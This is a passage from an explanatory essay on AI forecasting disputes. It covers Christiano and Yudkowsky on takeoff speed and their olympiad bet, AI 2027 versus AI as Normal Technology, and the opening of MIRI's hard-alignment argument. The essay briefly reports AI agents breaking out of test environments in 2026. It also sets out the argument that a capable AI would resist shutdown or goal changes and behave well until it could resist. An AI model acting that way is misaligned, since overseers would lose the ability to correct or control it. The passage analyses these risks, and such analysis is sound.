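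As Yudkowsky acknowledged, the Covid point has little to do with takeoff speed. Someone could accept Christiano's growth curve and still expect governments to waste the four years. The incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments, are also only weak evidence about takeoff speed. They were the kind of small, public failure one would expect on Christiano's view, but Yudkowsky had also said there would always be precursors of some sort. If Christiano's view gave such incidents a 90% chance and Yudkowsky's gave them 60%, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which moves even odds to 60:40 in Christiano's favour. The response of companies and governments will be a better test of Yudkowsky's pessimism, but it will test his view of how people behave rather than his view of takeoff speed.

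### The olympiad bet

During the debate, Yudkowsky sometimes judged whether a new piece of news favored his view or Christiano's. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, a transcript of some of their later exchanges, he calls one item "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". Two weeks later he writes that EfficientZero, a program said to learn Atari games from very little play, would falsify Christiano's view of modern AI if the claim held up. But neither man had written down beforehand how likely he thought such a program was. Without those two probabilities, no one can calculate a likelihood ratio, and each man could decide afterwards what his model had implied.

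Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for something to bet on. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right than if he was, such as the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the world ended, good but ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect programmers to earn that much either, and thought that nobody would spend $10 trillion on a model until after humanity had faced the alignment problem. He was happy to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the end of the world was already close.

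They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest of six problems for the world's best school mathematicians. Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach a gold-medal score, within the time limits, between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky never named a figure for that. They staked no money, only "epistemic credit", meaning how much weight onlookers should give each man's model afterwards.

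The credit is a likelihood ratio. If an AI won gold, the ratio would be 16/8 = 2, so an onlooker who began with even odds between the two models would end with odds of 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky's. The odds would be higher if Yudkowsky had really meant a figure above 16%. Christiano urged him to name a higher figure if he believed it, since Yudkowsky would then gain more by winning. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 84/92 = 0.91, and the odds would move only to about 48 to 52, because both men thought gold unlikely.

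Christiano measured credit in bits, where one bit is a factor of 2. A win for Yudkowsky was worth 1 bit, and a win for Christiano about an eighth of a bit. Before the contest, then, each could expect to gain very little by his own estimate:

Christiano: 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1 ≈ 0.04 bits

Yudkowsky: 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits

At that rate, moving from even odds to 100 to 1 would take well over a hundred independent bets. Christiano admitted that updating this way is slow and that a larger collection of bets would be better, but they had managed to find only one.

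### Gold, and who had predicted it

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, just enough for a gold medal. According to OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, its model worked, like the human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet.

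The betting site Manifold ran a public market on the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Months before the contest, traders argued over whether a new model could win the bet by solving the problems from a past olympiad. Christiano told them that he would judge by the 2025 olympiad alone. A reader's comment under his original post later reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming", so Christiano seems to have conceded.

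Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but others did better than both. One reader of Christiano's post had said 30%. Another had found the Manifold price at 58% and bet it down to 40%, and even a forecast of 40% would have earned 2.5 times as much credit as Yudkowsky's. The specialists in the 2022 tournament, at 8.6%, did about as badly as Christiano. Scoring two models against each other shows which did better, but both may still be poor.

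### How much the medal should move anyone

Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, his term for an abrupt one, from 30% to 50%. Those changes imply likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3, which are large updates to make from one school mathematics contest.

Christiano also said that a surprise medal would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded, well-funded fields, which was what he and Yudkowsky had been arguing about. Companies had invested little in automated theorem proving, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

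This second list has held up better than the first. A gold medal would have moved Christiano towards expecting a hard takeoff because he thought it would show that a burst of engineering could beat gradual increases in model size and data. But OpenAI used a language model that it described as general-purpose, and presented the result as continuing a steady trend. It estimated that top humans need about 0.1 minutes for a problem on one older mathematics test, 1 minute on the next, 10 on a third and 100 for an olympiad problem. Picking four tests afterwards can make progress look steadier than it was. Still, if the trend is real, the medal is an example of steep, continuous progress that arrived sooner than Christiano expected. Yudkowsky was more accurate about speed, but the bet did little to test whether progress comes in jumps.

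The medal may not have been much evidence of ability either. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had called medals "a fickle metric", because the score needed for gold depends on how well the human contestants do, and people and machines find different problems hard. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compared the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the models solved were rated 25 or less. Neither model solved the sixth, which was rated 50, a level Chen calls "brutal". Google had already announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30, and its specialized system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 olympiad.

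An olympiad usually has two hard problems, and only one other paper since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or less as the 2025 paper. With a normal paper that year, the models might have missed gold and Christiano might have won. He explained in 2022 that he thought a machine was more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem because, with four attempts, one year's paper might suit it. That is roughly what happened, though he had given it too low a probability.

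Epoch AI did find one real advance, in reliability. The models could submit only one answer to each problem, and they wrote five proofs that had no logical gaps and that a computer could not check automatically. This matters well beyond mathematics because much work consists of arguments that only a person can judge.

One of Christiano's readers thought updating by a factor of 2 was much too strong, since neither man had studied the question for long, and suggested about 1.05 instead. Christiano partly agreed. He said that the figures came from a few hours of thought by each man, and that people really want to know whose model of the world is better. He moved his sentence about doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky's view to a footnote.

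To include this discount in the arithmetic, suppose there is a 20% chance that the two men's figures followed from their views of takeoff, and an 80% chance that the figures were hunches about mathematics, in which case the probability of gold would be the same under either view, say 12%. The probability of gold is then 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 12% = 12.8% under Yudkowsky's view and 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 12% = 11.2% under Christiano's. The likelihood ratio is 1.14, so even odds become about 53:47. Marta, the civil servant, could reasonably decide that this shift is too small to change her sheet.

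### When AI does the research

The olympiad did not involve AI that improves AI, the part of the dispute that matters most for a fast takeoff. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the analogy of a nuclear reactor, where a small difference can have a very large effect. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the *multiplication factor* is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each one in the current generation. With a factor of 0.999, almost no neutrons remain after 10,000 generations. With a factor of 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start, which might destroy the building.

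A model from the economics of innovation shows when AI research would behave like the second reactor. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much a company can get done with a given stock of chips, and let R be the amount of research going into it. Then:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when research increases. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Each time A doubles, the growth rate from the same amount of research falls by a factor of 2^β.

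As long as humans do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If they are equal, A grows at a constant rate. If β is greater, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. The table sets λ at 0.75 and assumes the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

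| β | First four doublings, in months | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 10.1, 8.5, 7.1 | 5.2 years |
| 0.75 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 | 25 years |

Every row of the table describes a smooth curve, as Christiano would expect. But in the first row, AI software takes a year to double the first time and only 16 days the tenth time. A government used to the early pace would have very little time to react by then, so continuous progress can still produce the kind of surprise that worries Yudkowsky.

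The main objection to the accelerating rows is that researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. A company with a million artificial researchers and the same chips as last year might have most of them waiting to run experiments. Suppose research depends equally on labour and on chips for experiments, and the company gets no new chips. Then R rises only with the square root of A, and progress accelerates only if λ/2 is greater than β. With λ at 0.75, progress in the first row still accelerates, though more gently, but progress in the second now slows down. If research needs labour and chips in fixed proportions, extra researchers eventually add nothing.

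People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better researchers would waste fewer experiments and learn more from small ones, and that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. This could ease the bottleneck a good deal, but nobody knows by how much. Past progress is only limited evidence, because AI companies have added researchers and chips at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

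### What forecasters expect from automated research

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study on this question in 2025 with ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI. They measured progress in *effective compute*, the extra computing power a developer would have needed to match a newer model using older methods. The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be at least three times the earlier pace.

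The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups then gave new estimates, supposing that AI systems were outperforming human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, while the experts' median rose only to 20.5%. High scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would have changed neither group's estimate much, because many of them already expected such scores by 2027.

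So this pilot found a result that would bring sceptics close to the specialists, which the institute's earlier projects had mostly failed to do. But the agreement covered only the speed of research. The groups also estimated the chance of extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of Covid, or world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained when they imagined a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while many superforecasters thought that physical obstacles and human intervention would still limit the effects.

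The medians could easily have come out differently, because there were only 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude. A threefold acceleration is also much milder than anything in Yudkowsky's scenario, and Christiano could expect one too.

### What would separate the two views now

Christiano has proposed using the revenue of general AI systems to test whether takeoff will be slow or fast. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI transforms the economy first, so revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. A fast takeoff would come at some lower figure, which he supposed was equally likely to fall in any of the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. Once revenue passes $1 billion without a takeoff, two of the six are ruled out, and the likelihood ratio is 3/2 in favour of a slow takeoff. The ratio rises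 to 3 at $100 billion and 6 at $1 trillion.

One researcher who expected a fast takeoff objected that he had never made the prediction Christiano attributed to him. He argued that someone can believe a future kind of AI will take off quickly without predicting how much money today's kind will make. He compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which can't be used to predict how quickly a radioactive element decays but isn't considered flawed for that reason. Christiano replied that if today's kind of AI transformed the world first, that would be a slow takeoff, so anyone who expects a fast one must think revenue from today's kind will stop short of world-transforming levels.

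Christiano is right that there must be a ceiling, but he can't choose where other people put it. Revenue reaching $100 billion doesn't count against someone who has always put the ceiling between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. The test would work much better if people who expect a fast takeoff named their ceilings now.

World output is a worse test because it responds so late. Several years of growth at 10% or more would be strong evidence for Christiano, but ordinary growth today fits both views, though it might not fit Christiano's present view much longer. In his 2026 statement on joining OpenAI's board, he allowed for full automation of AI research within months and a burst of progress soon after. If that burst comes in 2027, there won't be time for world output to double over four years first. The early end of his range is therefore close to what he called a fast takeoff in 2018, unless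 the economy takes years to respond to the algorithmic progress.

The most direct evidence would come from inside AI companies. As AI takes over more of the research, someone could measure how long each doubling of software efficiency takes on a fixed stock of chips. In the second row of the table, each doubling takes only 16% less time than the one before. That would be easy to miss in noisy data, but after four doublings the time has halved. Yudkowsky's reactor would look like a poor comparison if AI were doing nearly all the research and the doublings kept getting longer. If they kept getting shorter, a government would want to know by the second or third doubling, since in the first row the third is complete after little more than two years.

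## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology on timelines

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what happens once AI does the research. People also disagree about how soon AI will do it, and the best-known statements of the two sides came out a fortnight apart in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor take the slower view. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades.

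### From longer tasks to superintelligence

AI 2027 relies heavily on METR's measurements of *time horizons*, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A system with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds at about 80% of tasks that take a skilled person three hours. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can extrapolate the trend.

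The forecaster must also decide how long a horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo and Lifland's first milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median guess for the 80% horizon this requires is one year, and that he thinks horizons now double every four months. METR's figure in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 645 times as long and would take 9.3 doublings to reach. The doublings would end in mid-2029 at four months each, or in the summer of 2030 at the 5.5 months Kokotajlo previously assumed.

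In AI 2027, automated coding leads to automated research because AI systems that write the software for experiments soon learn to design the experiments too. Each generation then helps build a better one, a feedback loop that Yudkowsky compared to a nuclear reactor. A single fictional company, OpenBrain, goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

Time horizons are a weak basis for such a precise story. In May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had, and testing for a one-year horizon would require tasks that take people a year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges two deeper problems. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether each doubling will take less time than the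 last, which can change the predicted date by years.

In that August update they therefore gave more weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1)/(uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months, which gives 5 × log₂(19) = 21 months, or May 2028. But nobody has measured the present uplift well. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, while starting from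 4, with the 3.5-month doubling time the staff surveys suggest, moves it to spring 2027.

### From capability to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages: *invention* of new methods, such as language models; *innovation*, which turns methods into products; *adoption* by people and firms; and *diffusion*, in which use spreads and organizations, laws and habits change to suit it. They argue that benefits and harms come mostly from the later stages, which have their own limits on how fast they can happen, so their argument doesn't depend on AI research slowing down.

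Safety is one of those limits. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in testing, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Errors like this are hard to find before a product is used on real patients, so hospitals and regulators move slowly.

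Reorganizing work takes even longer. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines, changed how they hired and gave workers more autonomy.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the outside world limits innovation too. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took two decades because each round put people at risk. Much of what a firm knows is also unwritten. New medical or economic knowledge requires experiments on people, and societies won't let AI companies run as many of these as they want.

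### What the two sides agree on

In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future, but found none. Carlini then drafted a joint article with Narayanan, Kapoor and three AI 2027 authors, including Lifland and Larsen. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, defines *strong AGI* as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply.

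Both teams of authors expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that early 2029 would look much like 2025, with people still employed to do most things. The AI 2027 team only narrowly agreed, with median dates for strong AGI of 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

Both sides also thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark in the companies' recent technical reports, but they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris through an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet, but not to be making scientific discoveries independently by early 2029. That last expectation now looks less likely to hold. In the August update, Brendan Halstead cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus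 5 matched human experts at *research taste*, roughly the ability to pick promising research directions, on tasks with verifiable answers.

The two sides also agreed on two conditional claims. The first is that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, because automating one part of a job leaves people doing the rest, which becomes the bottleneck. The second is that AI won't be normal at all if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that, in that case, their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

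More surprisingly, both sides also agree on much about safety. They think that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems will remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They want more alignment research, as well as safeguards that work if alignment fails. They would not let current AI control nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions.

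Their shared policy list would require developers to disclose their safety measures and publish detailed reasons for believing their systems are safe. Independent auditors would test systems during and after training, and the law would protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. Governments would hire enough technical experts to follow the industry. Both sides think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it against cyberattacks. They also think rapid AI self-improvement in secret could be catastrophic and governments should watch for it.

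### What they still dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks reveal little about real work, because the tasks that are easiest to score are the least like professional practice. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, which rewards memory, but preparing a case takes judgement. They expect people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 accepts that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work but treats it as smaller, and expects AI to overcome failures like the flight booking within about ten years.

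Their fuller reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit where Kokotajlo and Lifland work. It argues that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious. While hospitals were failing to find a good sepsis tool, doctors were using ChatGPT, and in one study 76% of them used it for clinical decisions.

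In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures mix serious uses with trivial ones. The American Medical Association also found that most doctors use AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. In 2023, 11% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, and in 2024, 12% did.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case about medicine, but the AI 2027 scenario could still happen if hospitals took 40 years to reorganize. It depends on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies already use their own newest models. To rule the scenario out, Narayanan and Kapoor need their stronger claim that nobody can build strong AGI inside a laboratory, because it would have to learn from real-world events at the speed they happen.

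The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars took two decades because today's AI needs so much data, and that could improve. The comparison leaves out the sixteen years teenagers have already spent learning how objects and people move, but it does show that the data requirement isn't fixed. Whether AI research inside a company can overcome it is probably the main crux, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this. They don't expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, but they write that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved.

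The two sides also disagree about whether AI can far outperform people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for that limit to be exactly at the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they are comparing AI with people who use tools, including AI, and that such people keep improving. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because better AI also improves the people's forecasts.

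The AI Futures Project also complains that Narayanan and Kapoor won't give dates. When asked about 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor say it will look much like 2025. They say scenarios for 2035 or 2045 make sense only to people who already share the opposing worldview. Their position gives a newcomer a well-argued model of slow change but no probabilities.

### Dates for different machines

Some of the disagreement about timelines disappears when you compare the milestones. All the forecasts below are medians except the first, which comes from the forecasting site Metaculus.

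| Milestone | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| "Human-machine intelligence parity" on Metaculus (Narayanan and Kapoor) | AI matches people on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science | 95% by 2040, as quoted in April 2025 |
| Automated Coder (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | An AI company would sooner lose its engineers than its AI | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030, as of April 2026 |
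| Strong AGI (Lifland and colleagues) | AI does virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them | Kokotajlo 2030, Larsen 2033, Lifland 2035, as of November 2025 |
| AGI in the LEAP survey | Most of the panel agree that a product on sale qualifies | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Kokotajlo's 2028 and 2030 dates refer to different systems, so they don't reflect a change of mind. Forecasters sometimes call a system that only has to pass exams *weak AGI*, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the Metaculus version is too watered down to show much about AI's effects. They could accept the 95% figure without moving their own timelines earlier.

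Forecasters can disagree about timelines even when they use the same definitions. Lifland and Kokotajlo mean the same thing by an Automated Coder, but their forecasts for it were still two years apart in April. People can also agree about benchmarks but disagree about dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and the company Mechanize, who differ over how much can be inferred from benchmark scores about how close human-level AI is.

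### How the forecasts have fared

AI 2027 contains enough numerical predictions to be checked against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) does this by dividing actual progress by predicted progress. For example, AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 20% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Across all categories, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

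The 65% depends on some judgement, and the graders also wrote the scenario. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. The time horizon forecast has more than one version because the original graph contained an error, and METR's measurements were slightly ahead of one version and at 66% of another.

The August grading put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo uses about 75%. AI 2027 reaches automated coding around the start of 2027, some 20 months after publication. Those 20 months become 31 at 65% of the pace, ending in late 2027, or 27 at 75%, ending in mid-2027. Part of the improvement may come from the method, because the August grading left out the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor result on SWE-bench.

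The end of 2026 will provide a harder test. By then, a trajectory at AI 2027's speed would reach an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, while doubling every four months from 3.1 hours in May would give only about 12 hours. METR could probably distinguish the two, even if it couldn't measure the longer horizon precisely.

AI 2027's authors pushed their forecasts back during 2025 and brought them forward during 2026. When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. By November 2025, all three had moved their medians two to four years later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Their timelines shortened slightly in the August update, which was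 still the AI Futures Project's latest in late November.

Kokotajlo became more confident in August because time horizons, uplift and revenue "independently" gave him nearly the same date. The three estimates aren't fully independent, since he chose the parameters for all of them and ran them through one model. The authors admit that they may have been biased towards their existing views when choosing parameters, though they tried not to look at the results. Halstead, by contrast, lowered his results from the model to allow for whatever it leaves out. He cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

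These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Axios reports that in July most of the same people proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. The 2040 date is a goal, so it doesn't contradict a forecast of 2030.

Adoption evidence mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor, though much of it is old. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. Revenue favours AI 2027's faster timeline. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Both can be true if AI spreads quickly among programmers and slowly elsewhere, but AI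 2027's scenario requires rapid adoption only among programmers.

AI 2027 has been less accurate about society than about technology. Kokotajlo and his coauthors call public concern about AI their biggest predictive error, at least as their chosen survey measures it, and the merger of China's AI projects that the scenario describes had not happened by mid-2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, which was very accurate about the technology but not about its social effects.

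### Why the average can be the wrong forecast

Suppose a newcomer finds both models plausible. She might put a 90% chance on strong AGI by the end of 2035 if the fast model is right and 10% if the slow one is. The 10% has to be her own guess. If she gives the models equal weight, her overall probability is 50%. The table completes the example with invented figures.

| Strong AGI arrives | Fast model | Slow model | Equal mixture |
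|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 60% | 2% | 31% |
| 2031–2035 | 30% | 8% | 19% |
| 2036–2045 | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| 2046–2055 | 3% | 25% | 14% |
| Later or never | 2% | 50% | 26% |

The 50% correctly summarises her uncertainty, and she could bet on it, but it doesn't mean she should expect AGI in about 2036. The ten years after 2035 are the least likely decade in the table. Averaging the two models' medians, roughly 2030 and 2055, is worse because it gives 2043, which falls in a period that isn't especially likely under either model.

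So she should keep the two columns apart, record a weight for each, and update the weights with Bayes' rule. Suppose the chance that some company has AI doing nearly all its research by the end of 2028, several times faster than before, is 60% under the fast model and 5% under the slow one. If that happens, the likelihood ratio is 12, and the fast model's weight rises from 50% to 92%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40/95, and the weight falls to 30%. Higher benchmark scores would barely change the weights, because both sides expect scores to rise.

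The forecasts in each column also change. The probability that 2030 ends without strong AGI is 40% under the fast model and 98% under the slow model. If that happens, the fast model's weight falls to 40/(40 + 98) = 29%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2035 becomes 30/40 = 75% under the fast model and 8/98, or about 8%, under the slow model. The new mixture is 0.29 × 75% + 0.71 × 8% = 28%. Updating only the weights and keeping the original 2035 forecasts of 90% and 10% would give 33%.

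### Is there a coherent middle?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that combining parts of the two views to reach a middle position may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because each view is a connected account of how technology affects society. If their own view is wrong, they expect it to be wrong wholesale rather than slightly.

This is a good objection to picking 2043 and inventing a story to fit it, but not to the mixture, because someone who is unsure which of two accounts is true hasn't combined them.

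It also doesn't rule out a third account. Suppose AI does 70% of a company's research work almost instantly, and people do the other 30% at their old speed. Research then goes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as fast. A reader raised a similar case in a comment on the joint article, with people still supplying the new ideas. If AI took two years to get from 70% to 100%, the result would resemble AI 2027, while if it took 40, AI might look fairly normal throughout. An account in which it takes ten or fifteen years is also coherent.

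Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a person can consistently accept one set and reject the other. Someone could hold an intermediate view, expecting AI to spread slowly but still thinking that a single system inside a company might escape control.

*The future will be weirder than that* also allows only two plausible futures, but different ones. Either AI progress slows down, because it reaches a limit or because people stop it, or superintelligence brings digital minds and swarms of machines around the sun. Narayanan and Kapoor's main prediction falls between these two, since they expect society to change slowly even if capabilities keep rising quickly. Because one side of the debate expects such a future, it probably shouldn't be ruled out as implausible.

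The newcomer can add a third column for a middle model. If this model gives a 30% chance of strong AGI by the end of 2035 and a 45% chance in the following ten years, and she weights the fast, middle and slow models 40:20:40, her overall estimate for strong AGI by the end of 2035 falls only from 50% to 46%, and her estimate for 2036–2045 rises from 10% to 17%.

### Planning for the branches

Suppose Marta, the civil servant, is asked when a new AI inspectorate should open. If she reads the 50% as a date, she will choose 2036. That is probably years too late in the fast branch, and in the slow branch it may be a decade before the machines the inspectors are meant to check exist. She would do better to ask what each branch requires and by when. Audits, whistleblower protection and technical staff in government are useful in both, so she can start on those now. She could also draft stronger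 powers and name the evidence that would bring them into force, such as research at an AI company speeding up sharply.

Some policies help in one scenario and do harm in the other. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that limiting who may build powerful AI could help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market and leave many products with the same weaknesses. Encouraging companies to release their models openly has the opposite effects. A partial limit might leave the market concentrated and still fail to contain a superintelligence. They would cautiously favour openness for now and be ready to change course, but a government can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

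## Two views of how hard alignment is

An inspectorate that opens on time can still fail if nobody knows how to make AI safe. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both treat alignment as unsolved, but that leaves open how hard it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think nothing like today's methods could align a superintelligence. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the best-known case for this *hard view*. On the rival *engineering view*, companies can make AI safe roughly as they made flying safe, by testing, monitoring and repairing each generation and applying what they learn to the next.

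### The argument of the book

The first premise is that companies grow AI systems rather than design them. Programmers can read ordinary software line by line to find out what it will do. To make a language model, engineers set up billions of numbers and let a training program adjust them until the model performs well, and nobody can read the result. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can't predict its behaviour from its genes.

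The second premise is that training gives a system goals, and that these will differ from the ones its makers intended. A system can have a goal in this sense without having feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for example, defends its pieces, changes its plan when an opponent blocks it, and keeps working toward a win. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that any system that can finish long, difficult tasks must have the same persistence. But training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Natural selection favoured people who ate nourishing food, and it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might end up pursuing something that merely coincided with helpfulness during training.

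Third, people couldn't correct such a system once it was far more capable than they are. Whatever its goal, it would have a reason to stop them from switching it off or changing that goal, because of instrumental convergence. A clever system would also have a reason to behave well until it could resist successfully.

The last premise is that the first failure is final. Engineers normally learn from things that break, but they could not try again if a superintelligence took control. Yudkowsky and Soares compare aligning a superintelligence to launching a space probe, whose faults often show up only when it is too far away to repair.

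MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon, but they don't claim certainty. A note on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects the 99.999% figure that Hinton had attributed to Yudkowsky as "an insane degree of confidence".

### Where the critics disagree

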